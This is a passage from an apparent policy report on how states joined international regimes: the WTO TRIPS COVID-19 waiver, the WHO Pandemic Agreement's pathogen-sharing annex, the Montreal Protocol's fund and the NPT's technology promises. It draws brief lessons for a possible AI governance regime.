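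The eventual deal came out of closed talks between the United States, the EU, India and South Africa. Their text leaked on 15 March 2022, and a version with some options still undecided went to all WTO members in May. One option would have excluded any developing country that had exported more than 10 per cent of the world's COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Covington's *Negotiations Over a TRIPS Waiver for COVID-19 Vaccines Intensify* (2022) points out that this would have excluded only China. China objected to the formula but said publicly that it would not use the waiver, and ministers settled for encouraging countries that could already make vaccines to give up their eligibility.

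The WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), adopted in Geneva on 17 June, is much narrower than the sponsors had asked for.

| | Revised proposal, May 2021 | Decision, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights affected | Patents, copyright, designs, undisclosed information | Patents |
| Products | Vaccines, tests, treatments, devices, protective equipment and their components | Vaccines, with the ingredients and processes needed to make them |
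| Duration | At least three years | Up to five years |
| Who may use it | All members | Developing country members |
| Payment to the patent owner | None required | Required, though it may be lower for humanitarian supply |

A government using the decision can skip the usual attempt to negotiate with the patent owner and let the manufacturer export any share of the output to other developing countries. Most of the rest restates what TRIPS already allowed. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) calls the decision a narrow, temporary exception to an export restriction, "not a waiver". Scholars at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, who had opposed a broad waiver, reached nearly the same view. According to SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022* (2022), the decision does not substantively change the law apart from lifting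 the export limit.

### What became of the decision

The ministers had also promised to decide within six months whether to extend the waiver to tests and treatments. They missed the deadline because some members were still consulting at home on whether these products were scarce, according to a written answer to the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament. In late 2023 the WTO was waiting for a report on the same question from the US International Trade Commission. In February 2024 the TRIPS Council reported that it could not reach consensus. An earlier draft of the report had described the discussions as "exhausted", but some members had the word removed, according to KEI's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP*. The South African lawyer Fatima Hassan, who had addressed WTO members on the question, called the outcome a "slap in the face" in Medical Brief's *WTO Trips talks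 failure 'a slap in the face'*.

Any government that uses the 2022 decision must notify the TRIPS Council, and none appears to have done so. James Love of KEI thought five years was too short for any vaccine maker to benefit. A government would have to issue a licence, and a company would then have to develop the product, win approval and recover its investment before the right expired.

That right ends on 17 June 2027 unless the General Council extends it, taking into account the exceptional circumstances of the pandemic. An extension looks unlikely. The World Health Organization (WHO) ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, and no proposal to prolong the decision seems to be under discussion. Members were still discussing the lessons of the pandemic in spring 2026, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*. Trade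 β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) reports no real progress in any official WTO negotiation for at least two years. Since nobody has relied on the decision, its expiry would change very little.

### Were patents the bottleneck?

The vaccine shortage was severe and unequal. *From Necessity to Flexibility* reports that rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had bought 51 per cent of the doses in advance. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with roughly seven in ten in high-income countries. The share in low-income countries was still below one in five when ministers adopted their decision.

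Opponents of the waiver argued that suspending patents would not have produced more doses. A patent describes an invention, but it does not include everything a new factory needs to know to make a vaccine reliably at scale. Pfizer said its vaccine needed 280 components from suppliers in 19 countries, and in early 2021 manufacturers were competing for many of the same materials. Export bans also reduced supply. India, one of the waiver's two original sponsors, held back exports from the Serum Institute for much of 2021. The institute was a main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. It already had a licence from AstraZeneca, so patents did not cause that shortage.

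Moderna's October 2020 promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic was a partial test of waiving patents. No generic manufacturer brought a copy of the company's vaccine to market.

Supporters of the waiver, including the South Centre in 2022, replied that know-how was scarce because companies refused to share it. In June 2021 the WHO announced a hub in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Moderna and Pfizer, which sold vaccines of this type, declined to share their technology with the hub. Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the hub, worked from the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine and had made laboratory quantities by early 2022. So a capable company could reproduce the vaccine without the owner's help, but not quickly enough to matter in 2021.

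In 2021 Bolivia tried the legal route, notifying the WTO that it wanted to import 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from Biolyse, a small Canadian company. Johnson & Johnson refused Biolyse a licence, and Canada never added the vaccine to the list of products that its export law covers. Patents were clearly an obstacle, though Biolyse had never made a vaccine and might have failed anyway.

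The know-how objection is weaker against the original proposal, which covered trade secrets, than against the final decision, which covers only patents. *The TRIPS Waiver Decision at the World Trade Organization* criticises this limit at length. Yet even the original proposal would only have freed governments from their duty to protect trade secrets, without obliging Moderna to send engineers to Cape Town. A waiver can remove legal risk for manufacturers that already know how to make a product, but in 2021 almost nobody outside a few companies knew how to make mRNA vaccines.

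By 2022 weak demand and poor delivery had largely replaced the shortage of doses as the obstacle to vaccination. Aspen, a South African company with a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across Africa, struggled to get any orders. Vaccination coverage in low-income countries levelled off at about a third of the population, long after supplies had become plentiful.

Generic companies can copy an antiviral pill much more easily than a vaccine. Pfizer licensed its pill, Paxlovid, to generic manufacturers for 95 countries with about half the world's population, but other countries, including Brazil, depended on Pfizer's own supply and prices. The waiver would probably have done little for vaccines in 2021 and more for pills from 2022 onwards, but the decision ministers adopted covered vaccines and not pills.

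### Why nobody left

No state has ever left the WTO, not even over the TRIPS waiver. A government cannot withdraw from TRIPS alone, so leaving would have meant giving up the WTO's guarantees for its exports. Even a very bad year for vaccines did not outweigh that loss. The poorest members also had less reason to leave because their transition periods meant that TRIPS bound them only loosely.

Exclusion has become a weaker threat since 1994. Steinberg argues that Washington and Brussels could not repeat the power play because they have since signed many bilateral trade agreements that guarantee market access. A partner in one of these would keep that access even if it lost its WTO rights. A chip cut-off would likewise be a weaker threat against any state with a supplier outside the regime.

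A majority of members supported the waiver but got very little. Consensus protects existing rules, but it can also end a rule that most members like if that rule has to be renewed. For years, members had renewed a ban on "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS, in which one state challenges another's policy for undermining expected benefits without breaking any rule. Only the United States and Switzerland had reservations about continuing the ban. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 did not renew it, although Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Pending the Moratorium*, argue that such complaints remain impossible until ministers agree on their scope.

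This makes the terms at entry matter more to a state considering a new regime, since after joining it can improve them only with the consent of the members that benefit from them. The state therefore has more reason to hold out before joining, provided it can manage outside the regime, which most states could not do in 1994.

It's less clear whether the fight hardened positions in later negotiations. In February 2024 Ellen 't Hoen, who directs the group Medicines Law & Policy, predicted that the WTO's failure would increase pressure in the WHO's pandemic talks for strong provisions on technology transfer. Her comment, published by KEI, is a campaigner's forecast rather than evidence of what negotiators then did. A TRIPS Council report from the same month records that many members wanted deeper discussion of technology transfer and voluntary licences. But that demand was already several decades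 old, and the shortage of 2021 would have strengthened it even if nobody had proposed a waiver. Without something like negotiating instructions that cite the waiver as a reason, the claim that it made governments less willing to compromise is only an assertion. Many of the same governments brought the same demand to the pandemic talks. The annex there linking the sharing of pathogens to the sharing of vaccines is still unfinished and, according to the WHO (2026), may not be ready before May 2027.

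## The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

Developing countries asked for vaccines in return for sharing pathogen samples long before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia made this a condition by refusing to send the WHO its samples of a deadly bird flu. The dispute led to a system of contracts for flu, and negotiators in Geneva have spent about five years trying to agree on something similar for other diseases.

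### Indonesia withholds its viruses

For half a century, countries had sent flu viruses to a WHO network of laboratories and asked for nothing in return. The network tracked how the viruses changed and supplied strains to vaccine makers. Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1 bird flu in July 2005 and sent specimens to network laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong until it stopped in January 2007.

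CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises the explanation that the health minister and three colleagues later gave in a medical journal. Foreign scientists had presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or telling the government. WHO guidance from 2005 barred the laboratories from passing samples on without the supplying country's permission. In late 2006, officials learned that an Australian company was planning a vaccine based on an Indonesian virus, and Indonesia doubted it could afford to buy the vaccine. The government wanted a guaranteed share of whatever companies made from its samples. The American Society of International Law reported that Indonesia also opened talks about a vaccine with the American company Baxter.

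In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the lawyer David Fidler (2008) thought Indonesia's basic legal argument plausible, because the network had no treaty behind it and the health rules then in force did not cover flu. Revised International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, took effect in June 2007 and oblige states to report "public health information". The United States argued that this included virus samples, without preconditions, while Indonesia argued that it meant only information. Indonesia also appealed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' control over their genetic resources. Fidler considered this a poor fit, because the convention is meant for resources that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it.

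Indonesia had the samples, and that mattered more than the legal argument. It was one of the countries worst affected by H5N1, and scientists could not track the virus properly without its samples. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. In May the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, agreed to start negotiating a fairer system. Fidler concluded that the episode had shown other countries that withholding samples was useful.

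### A contract for flu

In 2011, after four years of talks, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. When a network laboratory sends one of these viruses to anyone outside the network, it records the shipment in a public tracking system and encloses a notice that the recipient must sign a contract with the WHO. Vaccine and antiviral makers choose at least two commitments from a list in the model contract, the WHO's *SMTA 2*. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it.

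Fifteen manufacturers have signed, five of them multinationals, according to the WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. Together they have committed about four times the vaccine available during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, presumably meaning the supply the WHO had to distribute. Manufacturers also pay into a preparedness fund based on their sales of seasonal flu vaccine. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that these payments are voluntary, although most companies make them, and that there is some frustration in the industry about how the WHO spends the money.

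No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver doses abroad while their own governments were demanding them. But these contracts are much closer to an access guarantee than the technology transfer article in TRIPS was. They state amounts and bind the companies that make the product, whereas the TRIPS article bound only governments. They also depend on how flu vaccines are made. Manufacturers usually start from a physical virus that the network has prepared, so a company that refused to sign would have trouble getting that virus.

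### From the missed deadline to adoption

In December 2021 WHO members decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty and aimed to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2024, but they missed the deadline. The draft WHO circulated that month still had brackets around much disputed wording. Negotiators had worked on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so the articles they had settled could not go ahead without the rest.

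Negotiators finished the text of the Pandemic Agreement on 16 April 2025. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), developing countries won one of their main demands, a fixed share of each participating manufacturer's production in a pandemic. The last dispute, over technology transfer, kept negotiators at the table for more than 24 hours. Some governments wanted transfer to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger duties. The final text refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so a company can decline to share its know-how. On technology transfer, developing countries gained little more than they already had under TRIPS.

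The Assembly's committee approved the Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Italy, Poland, Russia and the Netherlands among the abstaining states, but also Egypt, Iran, Jamaica and Paraguay. Their reasons ranged from national sovereignty to a lack of consensus. The United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving the WHO, did not take part. Health Policy Watch's *Country After Country Endorses Pandemic Agreement In Enormous Show Of Support* reports that the vote was held only because Slovakia insisted on it, and that 173 states were on the list to speak in favour. The full Assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day.

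### The figures in Article 12

Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers would share the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. *Pathogen sharing in the digital age* (Jon, 2025) calls it the Agreement's "grand bargain".

In the text that the WHO (2025) published, each participating manufacturer gives the WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production during a pandemic emergency. It must donate at least 10 per cent of production, and it reserves the rest of the targeted share for the WHO at affordable prices, "with flexibility" according to its nature and capacity. News reports often shorten this to "20 per cent for the WHO", but only the 10 per cent donation is a firm minimum.

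Manufacturers made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had taken part under these terms, the WHO would have received at least 1.1 billion doses free, and about 2.2 billion in total if they had met the target. COVAX delivered slightly under a billion that year. The timing would have mattered as much as the quantity, because "real-time" means that the WHO receives its share as doses leave the factory, without waiting for richer buyers' orders to be filled.

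The commitment has two large gaps. It covers only manufacturers that choose to participate, and it applies only in a pandemic emergency, a higher level of alarm than the "public health emergency of international concern" that the WHO declares for serious outbreaks. For that lower level, Article 12 calls only for "options" on access to products. An Ebola epidemic confined to Central Africa would not trigger the 20 per cent commitment.

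Article 12 leaves most of the operating details to an annex, including the definition of the pathogens it covers, the terms of access and the content of the contracts.

### Why nobody can sign

Under Article 31, the Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the PABS annex. Until then, governments cannot sign even the articles on disease surveillance, health workers and supply chains that negotiators settled in 2025. Once open for signature, the Agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

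The link protects the states that expect to share pathogens. The Agreement commits its parties to strengthen surveillance, and the annex would probably add a duty to share the pathogens they find. If the rest of the Agreement had opened for signature in 2025, rich countries would have had most of what they wanted and less reason to finish the part that costs their companies money. Article 12 also requires all elements of the system to start at the same time, so that states would not be sharing pathogens for years before the contracts were in place. In the rule for joining, these clauses raise q, the chance that donors keep their promise, because developing countries do not take on their obligations until the promise is in writing.

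They also let a single dispute block everything else. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the main agreement was "kept hostage by this annex". Developing countries presumably intended this.

### Two models

A working group of member states began negotiating the annex in July 2025 and was supposed to deliver it to the May 2026 Assembly. The Africa Group, made up of the WHO's African member states, submitted its first proposals in August. *Africa’s Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement’s PABS Annex* describes the proposals' emphasis on sovereign rights and enforceable obligations. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries, led by the Africa Group and a 33-country alliance called the Group for Equity, submitted complete draft contracts for manufacturers to sign.

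The working group did not finish in time, so on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave it another year, until May 2027. The decision also widened the group's mandate to include "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". Buder (2026), who follows the talks for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes this change as significant in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The Assembly could hold a special session as early as the end of 2026 if negotiators agreed sooner, but people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

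Negotiators were considering two models by July 2026. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ mainly in who holds the pathogens and the data, and in what a company must do before using them.

Under the Africa Group's federated model, pathogen samples and sequences stay with the country or with a regional centre. A manufacturer gets access to them only after it accepts a data access agreement with that country or centre and signs a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

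The EU's hybrid model offers several routes to pathogens and sequences and keeps open databases, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026). Anyone can read an open database, so access to it cannot depend on signing a contract. For companies that took that route, the duty to share benefits would then have to begin later, for example when they developed or sold a product. The dispute over databases is therefore also about when obligations start.

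A second disagreement is over the contracts. Developing countries want the annex to include complete standard contracts that every manufacturer would sign on the same terms. The alternative, Buder explains, is an annex that sets only minimum requirements and leaves the WHO to negotiate with each company afterwards. Companies would then have more room to bargain, and governments would have to adopt the annex before they knew what any company had accepted.

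### The case for contracts and the case against

The 80 countries' drafts would require manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and grant non-exclusive licences for pandemic products. These requirements go well beyond the 20 per cent in Article 12, which treats licences and technology transfer as options. Zampetti called this a "transactional approach" unlikely to produce good results, and complained that the annex had become ideologically driven.

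Indonesia replied on behalf of the Group for Equity when talks resumed a week later. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes its delegate as saying, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to rely on ad hoc negotiations in the middle of a pandemic. Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected voluntary contributions as a substitute.

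Events in 2021 support them. Countries that had shared samples quickly were among the last to receive vaccines, and South Africa faced flight bans within days of reporting the Omicron variant in November. It is also strange to call a demand that companies sign a contract "ideological" when 15 manufacturers have already signed similar contracts for flu.

The EU's practical worries are more persuasive. It doesn't want a country to find a dangerous pathogen and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many developed countries want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Other governments reply that a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate risk to people, and they want to assess the risk before notifying anyone. Ramakrishnan writes for the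 Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but describes both sides' positions in detail.

The same report gives the clearest evidence from these talks of states making a safety duty depend on access. Some developed countries wanted the system to cover pathogens that could cause smaller emergencies, but would not commit to sharing products at that stage. A developing-country delegate said that as long as developed countries objected to access contracts and early benefits, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share samples and sequences. Delegations have broadly agreed on the steps that would follow the discovery of a pathogen, including risk assessment and notification, but not on whether those steps will be legally binding. Ramakrishnan expects this to depend on what the system offers in return.

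A single delegate, speaking anonymously during a negotiation, may have been stating a bargaining position rather than what the government would finally accept. But governments have repeated the demand since 2007, in several forums and under different ministers, which makes a pure bluff less likely.

### How much leverage a pathogen gives

James Love of the campaign group KEI argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that access to pathogens gives developing countries little reliable leverage, because companies can usually get the same pathogen elsewhere. He adds that tracing which sample or sequence a company used may be technically impractical, and that making access conditional slows research that everyone needs. He would instead attach benefit-sharing obligations to the authorisation and sale of pandemic products, where governments can require manufacturers to comply.

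COVID-19 strongly supports this argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020, and Moderna used it to design its vaccine within about two days, without a sample. A pandemic virus also reaches dozens of countries within a few weeks of appearing, and any of them can share it with a manufacturer. The United States, now outside the WHO, has been negotiating health aid agreements with individual African governments that include sharing pathogen samples.

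Indonesia had unusual leverage in 2007 because H5N1 was not spreading between people around the world, so the strains circulating in Indonesia were hard to get anywhere else. A country has the most leverage over a new pathogen in the first days of an outbreak, before it crosses the country's borders, which is also when withholding it does the most harm.

Pakistan disputed this view when the working group met in November 2026, arguing that being able to find a pathogen somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The argument has some force, since a large company might well prefer a contract to years of lawsuits over whether it had used a sequence illegally. But in an emergency, with governments desperate for vaccines, that legal risk would probably not stop anyone from using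 the sequence.

Love's alternative also has a weakness, which is that the governments with real power over authorisation and sale are those with the largest markets, such as the EU, Japan and China. If a small African country refused to authorise a vaccine until the manufacturer donated doses, the manufacturer would lose very little and the country's own people would go without. Developing countries would therefore be giving up their own weak leverage for stronger leverage held mostly by others, and they would need rich governments to promise to use it. India, Brazil and Indonesia could apply some pressure, especially together.

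In *Beyond frictionless access*, Shao (2026) proposes a compromise in which scientists could use pathogens and sequences freely for surveillance and non-commercial research. Full duties would begin when a company made material use of them in developing a product, filing a patent, applying for approval or selling. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier, and a company would owe benefits if it had used one in a covered activity, with no need to prove that it led to the product. Shao admits that states supplying pathogens may see the plan as weakening their control and delaying benefits. A contract also binds only the company that signs it, so the WHO could not compel manufacturers that stayed outside. Shao suggests bringing them in with incentives, or with national laws and procurement rules where governments agree.

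The choice between access and sale may be less stark than the negotiations suggest. Under the flu framework, a company signs when it receives the virus and delivers most of what it owes only when a pandemic comes. A PABS contract could work the same way, with an early signature that gives developing countries the certainty they want and costly duties that begin only when there is a product to share. Companies that used only open databases would still avoid these duties unless regulators required a signed contract before approving a pandemic product. Adding that requirement would combine the federated model with Love's proposal, but the EU would have to give up much of its position.

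### The health regulations that passed

On 1 June 2024, a week after the Agreement missed its deadline, the same governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus in the Assembly. The amendments create a new "pandemic emergency" level of alarm, which is also used in the later Agreement. They add equity and solidarity to the principles of the regulations and set up a financing mechanism that the Agreement will also use. They also direct the WHO to help remove barriers to health products, but they do not guarantee doses to anyone.

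| | Health regulations, 2024 amendments | Pandemic Agreement with annex |
|---|---|---|
| How a state joins | Automatically, unless it rejects them in time | It must sign and ratify |
| Sharing of samples | Still disputed | A central duty |
| Health products | The WHO helps to improve access | Target of 20% of participating manufacturers' production |
| Status in December 2026 | In force for most states | Not open for signature |

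In 2022 the Africa Group and Bangladesh proposed duties to scale up production and allocate products fairly in an emergency, but the final amendments contain only much softer versions. Still, no bloc stopped the consensus. The most obvious explanation is that the amendments added only modestly to existing duties, since almost every country already belonged to the regulations and had to report outbreaks. Rich countries accepted the equity language easily because it did not commit their companies to anything.

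Developing countries also kept their leverage, because the amendments did not settle the old question of whether states must share samples. Governments that accepted the amendments could still withhold pathogens during the talks on the Agreement. They could accept soft language in the amendments because they expected to win firmer terms in the Agreement. This weakens the regulations as a precedent for joining without access, since the same governments might have been less willing to accept the amendments if no other text had been on offer.

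Procedure also mattered, because amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline. Indonesia became bound by the 2005 version this way. A government that is lukewarm about a text may simply do nothing, which would bind it to an amendment but not to a treaty that it has to ratify. The United States, however, rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025.

These explanations overlap, and two texts are too few to separate them. I think the main one is how much states would have to give up, because the disputes in the Agreement are concentrated in the one article where both sides would give up something valuable. An AI regime would look more like the health regulations if it asked states only to report AI incidents and use common tests, and more like the annex if it asked them to hand over something they could otherwise withhold.

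### What the delay costs

Whichever side is right, the delay means that if a pandemic other than flu began tomorrow, manufacturers would owe the WHO nothing. The resolution that adopted the Agreement urges states to act "on a voluntary basis" in that case (WHO, 2025), which is roughly what they did in 2021.

Whether it makes sense for a poor country to hold out depends on how likely a pandemic is. If, to use invented values, the chance is 2 per cent a year and the weaker form of the annex would be worth 1,000 units to the country in a pandemic, the country loses 20 units on average for each year of delay. If binding standard contracts would add 300 units to that value, they would be worth 6 units a year, or 60 over ten years. Waiting one more year is then worthwhile if it brings more than a one-in-three chance of winning the contracts. Waiting two years would require a chance of more than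 two in three.

The current outbreaks are a weaker reason to hurry than they appear. Cullinan reports a fast-growing Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the return of mpox. The 20 per cent target would not apply to either unless it became a pandemic emergency. A finished annex might still have helped through its options for smaller emergencies, but developing countries are holding out partly because those options are so vague.

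The talks also risk losing momentum, as one of the Agreement's architects publicly warned in September 2026 (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Heads of government have at least kept up the formal pressure. In a declaration drafted for a meeting on 25 September, they looked forward to a "timely conclusion" of the talks (United Nations, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*, 2026), and the General Assembly adopted the declaration that autumn.

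The working group met again from 2 to 13 November 2026. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had co-chaired the final stage of the talks, returned to help lead the group. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told negotiators that they did not need a perfect system for all time. Algeria, for the Africa Group, replied that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of the countries that provide pathogens. The session ended without an annex. Governments repeated their commitment to finish it by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

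Even if they meet that date, the Agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect. The WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 and took 21 months after adoption to enter into force. At a similar pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, nine years after the start of the pandemic that prompted it.

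## Treaties that paired limits with promised benefits

The Pandemic Agreement is not yet open for signature, so it provides no evidence yet on whether guaranteed access brings states into a regime. Three older regimes offer better evidence. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer added a payment guarantee after India and China stayed out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised technology in vaguer terms. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, promised no benefits and relied on penalties.

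### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1999. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. The agreement had no fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, and India and China did not join.

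China and India used very little CFC per person, and both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator. Switching early meant paying the foreign companies that were developing the substitutes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the 60 parties already accounted for more than 90 per cent of production and consumption, but the two countries, which had not joined, held over a third of the world's people. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, told the meeting that there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without incentives for such countries. Other governments cared because, if these countries industrialised with CFCs, their growth could cancel the cuts made elsewhere.

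At that meeting, in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. They could add up to $80 million as more countries joined. The terms did not name India or China, but later events suggest the negotiators had them in mind. China acceded on 14 June 1991, and a week later the parties raised the fund by $40 million to $200 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/22*. India acceded on 19 June 1992, according to a United Nations treaty notice (1992), and the total then rose to $240 million.

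Forty million dollars over three years was less than four cents for each person in China, so the sum alone is unlikely to have changed Beijing's mind. The rule behind it was worth far more. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* required the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying, such as converting a factory or paying royalties on a patented process. This money had to be additional to existing aid. Rich countries owed shares based on the UN's scale of dues, with the United States capped at 25 per cent, or $13.3 million a year. Developing countries held seven of the 14 seats on the fund's committee, and any decision that went to a vote needed a majority of both developing and rich countries.

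The London changes also tied the limits to the money. Under the new Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial help and technology transfer. A country that could not meet its targets because help had not arrived could notify the secretariat. The other parties had to consider its case at their next meeting and could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until then. Under the rule for joining set out earlier, this clause reduces a country's loss from a broken promise, because its obligation weakens if the donors fail to pay.

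India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate both promised to recommend it to their governments. Each country joined the Protocol on the same day that it accepted the London changes. The guarantee is the most plausible explanation for why both countries joined when they did. Their earlier refusals may have been a bargaining position, but the other parties could not count on that.

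The fund does not explain why most of the others joined. The list of pledges drawn up in London includes 23 low-consumption developing countries, among them Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Kenya, that had joined before the fund existed. Many probably expected help, since the parties had begun discussing a funding mechanism in May 1989. But six had joined before those discussions began, judging by the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010). Most of the 23 used few CFCs and had ten years before any limit took effect, so joining required little of them.

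### What the trade bans added

The Protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs and then refuse to import those products from outsiders.

The accession dates suggest that these bans mattered. Eight states joined in 1991, 21 in 1992 and 31 in 1993, not counting new states such as Croatia that took over a predecessor's membership. A small country that imported all its refrigerant would have lost its legal supply in January 1993 if it had stayed out. But the fund began paying for projects in the same period, so joining brought both the money and the supply. Brack, who studied the trade provisions in detail, concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories. That seems right, but it remains unclear how many states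 the money would have attracted by itself.

India and China made their own CFCs, so the export ban threatened them less. South Korea was more exposed because it exported large quantities of electrical goods to rich countries. At the parties' 1991 meeting in Nairobi, its delegation warned that sharp cuts could cause serious unemployment and hoped for voluntary technology transfer and "appropriate financial resources", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). South Korea joined eight months later. The threat of losing export markets probably influenced Seoul more than the fund did, although no published record of the cabinet's reasoning settles this.

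### Did the donors pay?

Donors were slow to pay at first. Halfway through 1991 the Multilateral Fund had received $12.7 million of the $53.3 million pledged for that year. The Soviet Union had pledged almost 12 per cent of the total, and after it collapsed its successor states fell far behind on payments. But donors have renewed the fund every three years since. The fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Developing countries phased out CFCs by 2010, with a few exemptions. Scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again once the finding became public.

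The promise of technology was weaker, because governments could promise their own money but not what private companies owned. Each party had to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions". One developing country's delegate complained in London that rich governments could pass laws against exporting ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of the ozone-friendly kind. The complaint proved justified when Indian companies tried to buy the technology for HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators, and a foreign owner quoted about $25 million, far above what they considered reasonable. An Indian company eventually developed its own process after the dispute, which Watal, the TRIPS negotiator, later wrote about.

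The money is now in doubt too. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. China and India ratified it in 2021. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an expert panel's estimate that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). This was 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need, and 28 per cent less than the $965 million budgeted for the previous three years. Developing countries accepted the HFC limits before they knew this figure. They can still use the clause in Article 5, which may prove to be the most valuable concession they won in 1990.

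### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, while every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

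Article IV of the NPT names no supplier, price, quantity or date, so on the scale from aims to binding contracts it is a best-effort clause. States can also get much of the help without joining the treaty. The IAEA gives technical assistance to its own member states, including Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT. States outside the treaty can have influence at the IAEA too. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. India, which has also never joined the NPT, regularly holds one of the 13.

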